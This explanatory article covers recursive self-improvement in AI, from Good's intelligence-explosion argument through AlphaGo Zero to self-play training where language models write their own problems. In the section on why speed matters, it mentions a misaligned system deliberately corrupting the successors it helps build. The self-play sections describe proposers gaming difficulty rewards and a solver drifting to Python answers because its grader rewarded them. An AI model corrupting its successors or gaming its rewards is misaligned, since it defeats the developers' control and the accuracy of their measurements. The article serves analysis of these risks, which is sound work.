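# Recursive self-improvement in AI: self-generated problems, accelerating gains and the limits of the loop

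## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable one, which in turn helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, when no machine was close to running one. Parts of the loop are now routine. Language models write code and run experiments at the companies that train them, and they generate some of the data used to train later models. Some people expect the loop to speed up. One argument for this is that a model that practises on problems it creates can set itself harder problems as it improves, so its gains should come faster and faster. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how models learn, and some care with the term "recursive self-improvement", which people use for at least three different things.

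### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. This reduces the average prediction error, called the loss. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed into it.

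Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text well. Reinforcement learning adds practice. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the model tries to solve an equation sixteen times and gets the right answer four times, a success rate *p* of 0.25. The update makes the reasoning in those four attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other twelve less likely. No person has to write out a solution for the model to copy, but training still needs a problem and a verifier, which is whatever decides if an answer is right. A set of tests can verify a computer program and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but there is no similarly reliable verifier for an essay.

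All of this uses compute, the calculation that chips carry out. Laboratories use it for training runs, for experiments that guide the next training run, and for inference, which means running finished models. More compute generally makes models more capable, but so do better methods. Researchers track the contribution of methods as algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, *A* has doubled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. That figure is for reaching one fixed target, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which is modest by now. A fuller account would also have to cover what models can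 do with their training and how the gains depend on scale. Efficiency is still the natural place for a self-improving system to start, because a better algorithm doesn't require a new chip factory.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.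 Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

The early steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small or slow. If the first redesign brings a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the gains continue forever but the total levels off at about 21%. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's conclusion needs something like this premise, but he does not argue for it in his paragraph.

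The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and its origin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with popularising it and plausibly with coining it in 2001. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses the term for an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, and explains why that should matter by comparing it to reinvesting interest from bonds. An investor who spends the interest collects returns that grow linearly, *y* = *mt*, but using it to buy more bonds produces compound growth, described by d*y*/d*t* = *my*, with the solution *y* = e^(*mt*).

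The bond equation alone gives only steady exponential growth, which is roughly what technology has shown so far. Yudkowsky argued for something sharper, because this growth came from researchers whose brains stayed the same. If the researchers improve too, the rate *m* should itself change. Either improvements fail to lead to further improvements and the process dies away, or it takes off. Yudkowsky thought a smooth course between the two, at a pace people could follow, would be an unlikely coincidence.

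Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast this prediction as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with a nuclear pile. A pile's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes; in a bomb, *k* may be about 2.3. Nobody knows the corresponding number for machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky cautioned that the analogy with uranium proves nothing about minds.

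The early idea that a seed AI would edit its own source code is dated. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which people cannot read as they read a program. A commenter on the 2008 post correctly guessed that the code would be small and the "mind" a vast collection of learned coefficients. A language model improves itself mainly through more training or by helping to build a successor.

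### Three meanings now in use

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted current uses of the term by how strict a feedback loop each speaker requires. Some speakers accept any feedback from AI to AI development. METR's examples are Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI; Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models; and the online forum LessWrong. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately adopts this broad sense to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Even the broad sense requires the system to get better at getting better, as Yampolskiy (2015) put it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. This excludes a spam filter that learns from new mail, because it only gets better at sorting mail.

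A stricter definition requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage gain per year keeps rising. Nathan Lambert uses this definition in his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* and lists three conditions for it: models must keep producing further models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the one before, and no friction may slow the growth. Lambert expects plenty of friction, hence the title. He expects AI to become central to its own development while progress stays closer to linear than explosive.

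In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark has also used the term more broadly. In his newsletter of the same month, he called full autonomy the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

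So people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of it has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, September 2026). In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote in a RAND Corporation paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Both statements can be true. Musk made both kinds of claim in March, saying that each Grok model builds the next and then that the process was not yet fully automated.

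The stricter senses also don't imply one another. A company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Growth could also become faster than exponential while people still chose every research direction. METR responded by dropping "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asking how strong the feedback is. The broad sense given at the start of this section does the least harm because it leaves autonomy and speed as empirical questions.

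### The training loop and the research loop

The word "loop" is also ambiguous. One meaning is the training loop, in which a model writes tasks, attempts them, and learns from the results. In a simple version, the model first acts as proposer and writes a small programming problem. It then acts as solver and attempts the problem. A verifier runs the code to check the answer, and the training program updates the model's weights. The updated model then writes the next problem. The training method stays as people designed it, and usually the verifier does too.

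The research loop runs across generations of models, so each cycle takes as long as building a model. At Anthropic, engineers direct the company's model, Claude, to write software used to build later versions of Claude. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. This loop can change the training method itself, as well as the hardware, the data and the choice of experiments.

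Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. They sorted 340 of the papers under training on self-generated data, rewards or teaching signals, and only 139 under automated research. They argue that the quality of the self-generated signal limits how much such training can improve a system, while improvement in automated research can compound from one system to the next.

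People nevertheless offer evidence about one loop as evidence about the other. Lambert, whose essay is mostly about the research loop, argues that agents working in parallel repeat each other, that good research means juggling many goals at once, and that a few people's intuition remains the bottleneck. A reader replied that new models will generate much better synthetic data, and that this flywheel "negates the complexity arguments". Better synthetic data would show that the training loop works well. To answer Lambert, the reader would also need to show that a model trained on such data had become better at building models, a step Lambert calls a big leap.

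The reverse inference also fails. If engineers using AI ship a new model in half the time, that is little evidence that the model can write problems it will learn from. The two loops may well reinforce each other, since a model that practises on code becomes better at engineering and can then help improve the practice. The size of this effect has to be measured.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

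Cunningham and colleagues separate three outcomes that discussions of the research loop often merge. One is that AI research becomes automatable, meaning that AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers for years afterwards, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

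Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If a company doubles its stock of chips and its models then improve faster, the extra chips may explain the whole change, rather than the feedback loop. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would happen with staff and chips held fixed. That depends on whether gains in ability raise the pace of research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it.

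An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense used in growth models, is a stronger condition still, because ability must go to infinity in finite time. Suppose ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then three, then one and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty-four months, so ability becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Now suppose the doublings take twelve months, then six, then four, then three, each time twelve divided by the number of the doubling. Growth is still faster than exponential, but the total time increases without limit, so ability is never infinite at any finite date. Ord points out that the usual growth equations cannot represent this second pattern, so under them all faster-than-exponential growth is explosive. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Some limit in the real process stops the acceleration first,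 and the dispute is about how far ability rises before then.

Good went from automation to explosion in a single sentence, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as an example of the confusion, because diminishing returns or a shortage of a vital input can stop the process at any stage in between. Real acceleration can also be brief if strong feedback later weakens.

### Why speed matters

The pace of improvement affects catastrophic risk because safeguards take time to build. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create danger relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand what is happening and respond. Bigger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lead of a few months over a rival would become a much larger gap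 in ability, which raises the stakes of a race. A thorough safety evaluation that takes three months is useful if a new model comes out every year, but if one comes out every two months, the developer will have replaced the model before its evaluation is finished.

Some dangers come from the loop itself. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could deliberately corrupt every system it helps to build. Anthropic also describes an unintentional version, in which the rare failures of present models compound from one generation to the next and grow harder to understand. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents inside laboratories already have access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so an outsider who compromised one could subtly shape later systems.

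People disagree about how little time there might be to react. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can count on any warning or time to react, because computers already work much faster than human thought. His argument assumes that an AI could improve a lot without waiting for new chips or slow experiments. Sarma and colleagues make a much weaker assumption, that gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them.

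Faster research might also help with safety. OpenAI has argued that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the company also said it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Much depends on which safeguards AI can accelerate. Those that consist of research might keep up, but others depend on more than research. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution.

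## The argument from harder problems to faster gains

A fixed set of practice problems becomes less useful as a model improves. If the model attempts a problem sixteen times and succeeds every time, the training program has no weaker attempts to discourage, so the model learns nothing more from that problem. Harder problems would help, but people write them slowly, and fewer people can write hard enough problems as the model gets stronger. A model that writes its own problems seems to avoid this shortage, since getting better at solving problems should also make it better at writing them. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, observe that a learner could keep getting new and harder data if the dataset were itself a learner.

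It is tempting to go straight from there to acceleration, but that step depends on at least five claims:

1. A stronger model can write harder problems that are still valid, meaning that they make sense and have an answer.
2. A verifier can check answers at the new level of difficulty.
3. The harder problems keep teaching the model something.
4. The skill carries over to tasks other than the ones the model set itself.
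5. Each round of writing, solving and updating yields at least as much gain, per unit of time and compute, as the round before.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A proposer can make a problem harder by adding conditions until they contradict each other, which makes it unsolvable. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two four-digit numbers and just as easy to check, but a model that already knows the method has little to learn from it. And a model could become excellent at puzzles it invents without getting better at medicine or at building the next model.

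If the first four claims hold in every round, the model improves in every round, but not necessarily by much. Only the fifth claim could make the gains accelerate, and it is too weak as written, because "at least as much" guarantees only steady progress. For gains to accelerate, each round must yield *more* per unit of time and compute than the last. Harder problems don't show that this will happen. A pupil who moves from fractions to algebra to calculus meets harder problems every year without learning any faster.

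### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 50 points on a scale that has no maximum, and its first round of self-training adds 10. Its later progress depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before it. The table shows the model's score for ratios of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The last column is used later.

| Rounds completed | Score if gains shrink (×0.8) | Score if gains are constant (×1.0) | Score if gains grow (×1.2) | Months elapsed if each round takes 25% longer |
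|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.6 | 100 | 124.4 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 94.6 | 150 | 309.6 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 99.4 | 250 | 1,916.9 | 342.9 |

If each gain is 80% of the last, the model adds 10 points, then 8, then 6.4, and so on. Over infinitely many rounds these gains add up to 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points, so a score that starts at 50 approaches 100 but never passes it. The model still improves in every round, so someone who checked only for improvement would always see the loop working.

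Constant gains, like the income of the investor who spends the interest, produce **linear growth**. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the result is **exponential growth**: the score goes from 50 to 60 to 72 to 86.4, up 20% each time. In **faster-than-exponential growth**, that percentage would keep rising. Acceleration is a weaker condition than exponential or faster-than-exponential growth, because it only requires each gain to be larger than the last. A loop can therefore speed up without being explosive. For example, gains of 10, 11, 12 and 13 points accelerate, although each is a smaller percentage of the score than the one before.

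All this assumes that every round takes the same time, say a month. Harder problems usually take longer, because the solutions are longer, the solver needs more attempts before one succeeds, and checking may take longer too. Suppose each round takes 25% longer than the last on the same chips. A constant gain of 10 points per round then means 10 points a month in the first round, 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and 5.1 in the fourth. The tenth round takes almost seven and a half months. The score still eventually passes any given number, but twenty rounds take nearly 29 years instead of 20 months.

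The loop accelerates only if gains grow faster than rounds lengthen. If each gain is 20% larger than the last but takes 25% longer to achieve, the points gained per month fall by 4% from one round to the next (1.2/1.25 = 0.96). A company could keep each round to a month by adding 25% more chips each time, if the work divides neatly among them, but the acceleration would then depend on its spending and would not be self-sustaining. Rounds might instead get shorter, because a better model may need fewer attempts at a problem of given difficulty. Experiments are needed to show whether rounds lengthen or shorten overall.

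### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from the board game Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and trained without any human games.

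Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network alone does not look ahead, so before each move the program runs a search, simulating 1,600 continuations and concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The search usually finds a much stronger move than the network's first choice. After the game, the training program adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. Because the network guides the search, these improvements also make later searches stronger.

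Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) divides this cycle into amplification and distillation. In amplification, extra computation makes the network play above its own level. In distillation, the network learns to play that way without the extra computation. The program can learn from itself because the search finds better moves than the network would produce alone. It would not improve if it copied only the network's unaided moves.

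Self-play also provides a suitable opponent. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, whatever moves they try, and one who plays only other beginners soon stops learning. AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength, so either side could win, and the opponent improved whenever it did. The best version so far played itself in batches of 25,000 games, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 games between the two.

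The games did get harder. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much as a human novice does. By 19 hours it had a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. Nobody had planned this order, and it differed from the order in which people learn. Human beginners learn about "ladders", a simple pattern of capture that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

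### The shape of the curve

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days, over 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A player with a 200-point Elo lead is expected to win about 75% of games.

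The 40-day run took about three days to get from random play to the level of the Lee Sedol version, another 18 to reach Master's level, and 19 more to finish 327 points above Master. The program gained roughly 60 points a day in the middle stretch and 17 a day in the last. These rates are approximate because the programs had more thinking time in the final ratings than in those taken during training, but the rating clearly rose steeply at first and then gradually flattened.

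AlphaGo Zero's gains shrank even though self-play always supplied an opponent, which is awkward for the argument from harder problems. The system had the feedback that the argument relies on. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe how each iteration made the system slightly stronger and the self-play games better, which in turn produced more accurate networks.

Why they shrank is less certain. Ord thinks the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose, so distillation had stopped working. Go also has a ceiling, perfect play, but nobody knows how far above 5,185 it lies. According to Chess.com's *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, Silver, who led the work, has suggested that the program's successor, AlphaZero, could become much stronger. Ord and Silver could both be right if a given network levels off but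 a bigger one with more training goes further.

Results from smaller games support that reading. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. In each training run, performance followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau, and the best models matched a program that plays perfectly on these boards. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that larger networks reached higher plateaus in Connect Four and Pentago, with ratings rising in proportion to the logarithm of network size.

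Jones also measured how much compute further improvement takes. Among the best models at each level of compute, a tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. On a fixed set of chips, each further 50 points therefore takes about a quarter longer than the previous 50, which almost exactly matches the worked example with constant gains and lengthening rounds. Jones looked for sudden jumps, which might have shown that a model had learned some key insight, and found none. But Hex has very simple rules, and Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to it.

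The shape of a progress curve depends on its units. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so adding 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three, which is odds of two to one. As compute increases steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise at a roughly steady pace, while Elo rises ever more slowly. Anyone who claims that gains are accelerating needs to name the scale and explain why it matters.

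### What the game supplies

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the rules of Go. Its search was possible because it could use them to determine exactly which moves were legal and what the board would look like after each one. A planner that mispredicts the consequences of its moves may get worse results by searching further ahead.

Go also had an exact result. Human players normally stop once they agree on who controls each area of the board, and their scoring conventions give no clear answer if they stop too soon. DeepMind therefore trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that gives a result for any final position. Every game ended in a win or a loss that clever play could not fake, and judging a game between superhuman players took no more work than judging one between beginners.

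So the first three claims in the argument were easy to satisfy in board games. Any position that arises from legal moves is a valid problem, the rules determine who won, and an evenly matched opponent keeps the outcome uncertain. But generating the games took a lot of computation. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 16 to train the networks on them.

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero, a more general program, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero passed Elmo, the leading program for shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), after two hours of training, and Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

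These results don't support the fourth claim, that skill transfers to other tasks, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that skill from self-play is general. DeepMind used the same human-designed algorithm for each game but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from random weights, so the copy that beat Stockfish at chess had learned nothing about shogi.

### The case for going beyond games

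A language model starts from a better position in this respect, because pretraining has already given it some competence at almost everything. Ord describes how the AlphaGo Zero cycle might apply. A model answers questions by reasoning at length, which serves as the search, and its successor learns to reach the same answers without the long reasoning. The successor then reasons at length itself, and the cycle repeats. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a similar argument in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Gwern thought that much of the value of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, lay in producing training data for the next model. Once o1 finds a right answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains, to give it better intuition.

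*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the broadest case. It argues that human data that can improve a strong model is running out, and that imitation in any case cannot discover what people do not yet know. There was already a hint of this in DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human players. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

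They propose using data that keeps improving as the learner does. Any fixed method of generating data, they say, will "quickly become outstripped", so the learner must get its data by acting and observing what happens. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

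Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-play systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill defined. They think agents can now do so by learning from measured consequences, which they call grounded rewards. An expert who judges a plan in advance will mark down good ideas they don't appreciate, but measuring the results afterwards avoids this problem. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes how the system combines these measurements, so a little human guidance can direct a lot of autonomous learning.

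Silver and Sutton make a serious argument for continued improvement, in which the world supplies plenty of harder problems. The argument doesn't establish that each round of learning will bring more than the last, and they don't claim it does.

The first reply is that the successful examples still resemble Go in having strict rules for success. A proof, for example, either passes a proof checker or fails. Heart rate and exam results are looser measures, since each can improve without the user getting what they wanted. Chen and colleagues report the same division in the research they surveyed, with self-training working where a system can check its answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrading elsewhere. Some of Kuba and colleagues' self-play runs decayed into nonsense, with the solver answering most requests in Python code because the model scoring the answers happened to reward it.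 Silver and Sutton expect people to notice and correct such failures as they arise, but accept that there is no guarantee.

A second difficulty is pace, which would remain a problem even if every measurement were perfect. Ord grants in his Forethought essay that the language-model version of the cycle might plateau early, need a much larger network for each new step, or take too long per step. Silver and Sutton themselves expect that the time real-world actions take may be a "natural brake" on self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second in its three-day run, while a fitness assistant that must wait a month to see if its advice worked completes twelve rounds a year. A million users would give the assistant far more data in each round, but each round would still take a month.

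## How a model writes problems at the edge of its ability

A computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second, so self-written programming problems avoid the long waits of real-world feedback. Math problems with short answers are nearly as convenient. Since 2025, several groups have had language models write their own practice problems in these areas and learn from them. Their experiments help show whether the problems get harder and whether the gains grow.

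### One round of the loop

Suppose the proposer writes a small Python function that reverses a word and deletes its vowels, and picks "planet" as the input. The verifier, an ordinary Python interpreter, runs the function and records the output, "tnlp". The solver sees the function and the input, and has to work out the output. It makes eight attempts and gets five right.

The training program uses those eight results to update the solver in the usual way. It also uses the success rate, five in eight, to measure how hard the problem was, and converts that measure into a reward for the proposer. The proposer becomes more likely to write the kinds of problem that earn high rewards, and the next round begins. Often the same weights are used for both roles, with different instructions, so training the model to write problems also changes how it solves them.

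The proposer's reward has to fall when problems become too easy. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps. But a reward for difficulty alone would favour problems with no solution.

Researchers faced this problem long before language models could write exercises. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of one agent inventing questions for another to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s. In 2018 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented a version called asymmetric self-play, in which one agent, Alice, carries out a task in a simulated world and another, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward rises with the time Bob takes and falls with the time Alice takes, so the tasks with the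 highest reward are quick for Alice and slow for Bob. Alice also has to complete each task first, which rules out most impossible ones.

In PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, one agent designs environments such as mazes, and two others, the learner and a second agent, try to get through them. The designer's reward is the "regret", the second agent's score minus the learner's. The designer gets no reward if both agents fail because the maze is impossible, or if both succeed because it is trivial. It is rewarded only for mazes that are possible but that the learner has not mastered. Most language-model systems get similar information without the extra agent by having the solver try each problem several times. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the problem can be solved and the solver still has something to learn.

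### Why middling problems teach most

Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solver's average success rate, but gives nothing if all attempts fail or all succeed. R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which is highest when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. It also penalizes repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. If twenty questions in a batch of a hundred are near copies, each loses 0.2.

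The argument for problems of medium difficulty is based on the variance of the solver's scores. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the solver is right with probability *p*, the average score is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = ½.

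Variance matters because a common training method compares attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and strengthens or weakens the attempt in proportion to the difference. The table shows what happens when a solver makes eight attempts at each of three problems. The last column ignores the repetition penalty.

| Correct attempts | Difference for each right attempt | Difference for each wrong attempt | Variance | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
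|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The model learns nothing from the first problem because all eight attempts succeeded, and it would learn nothing if all eight had failed. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, discard groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail for this reason. The second problem gives the training program four good attempts to encourage and four bad ones to discourage. For the third, training depends heavily on one success.

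Many training programs, however, also divide the differences by their standard deviation, which removes much of the middling problem's advantage in the size of the update. A middling problem still wastes fewer attempts, because its eight results are less likely to be all the same. The chance of that is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is under 1% at *p* = ½, 34% at *p* = ⅛ and 85% at *p* = 0.02. Absolute Zero compares each attempt with the average for a whole batch of similar tasks, so even a problem that the solver always gets right has some effect on the weights.

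The two rewards are also highest at different levels of difficulty. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a larger reward for harder problems but none if all eight of the solver's attempts fail, which often happens when the solver almost never gets a problem right. The expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is highest when *p*, the solver's chance of success on each attempt, is about 0.26. A proposer that learned to maximise this reward perfectly would write problems the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time under R-Zero's reward.

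Neither reward measures learning directly. A coin toss has the maximum variance, but practice doesn't make anyone better at predicting it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out that a proposer free to write its own tests could write one that passes at random a fifth of the time. The solver's mix of passes and failures would then stay ideal forever, but the solver would learn nothing. A proposer could also keep the success rate at its target by sticking to one narrow kind of problem, such as ever longer multiplications. These strategies are theoretical, but they show that a proposer can earn full reward after useful learning has stopped.

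### Practice with a code interpreter

Absolute Zero builds every task from a program, an input and an output, and hides one of the three from the solver. In a deduction task, like the "planet" example, the solver predicts the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that fits. More than one input can fit, since "plant" also produces "tnlp", so the interpreter runs the solver's answer through the program instead of comparing it with the original word. In an induction task, the solver is given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on examples it was not given.

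Training starts with one trivial program, which returns its input. Each time, the proposer receives six earlier tasks and has to write a different one. The interpreter rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages, or give different outputs when run twice, which catches only the most obvious randomness.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The coding version with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, which raised its average from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in their comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6.

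The mathematics result is good evidence that skill can carry over to other tasks, because the model had practised only on programs. Coding models trained on human-written problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in mathematics. Some of the model's improvement may have come from mathematics it had seen in pretraining, since the coding version started out weaker at mathematics than the ordinary version of the same size.

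It is less clear how much harder the problems became. The solver's answers grew longer during training, especially in abduction tasks, where it tries one input after another. Harder problems could explain this, but so could the solver learning to check its work. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model, with 3 billion weights, seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights kept improving.

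Larger coding models learned more from their own problems, with the three sizes gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The two larger models started with almost the same average score, 40.2 and 40.1, so starting scores can't explain the three-point difference in their gains, but size probably does. Self-play doesn't make a model bigger, so this pattern gives no reason to expect each round to help more than the last.

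### Practice without an answer key

An interpreter can't run an algebra word problem, so R-Zero takes the solver's most common answer as correct and uses the share of attempts that agree with it as *p*. Lili Chen and colleagues used the same kind of vote in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), where a person supplies only a topic, such as three-digit multiplication. For programming topics, their proposer writes both the problems and their tests.

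R-Zero's proposer and solver start as copies of one model but have separate weights and take turns training. The proposer trains first, while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and the solver trains on the questions that remain. This filter removes easy questions and also many that make no sense, because the solver's answers to those tend to differ. Without the filter, the average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7. Without the repetition penalty, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

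Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score from 42.6 to 49.9 in mathematics and from 26.3 to 31.2 in general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in mathematics and from 32.0 to 34.5 in general reasoning. These figures are from the paper's main results tables, and the mathematics scores in its text differ by up to a point.

Most of R-Zero's improvement came early. A solver with 4 billion weights scored 45.0 in mathematics after training on questions from an untrained proposer. The first full round of R-Zero beat that by 3.7 points, reaching about 48.7, and the next two rounds together added only about one point. Every model size that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse with further rounds. The model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion model peaked after the third.

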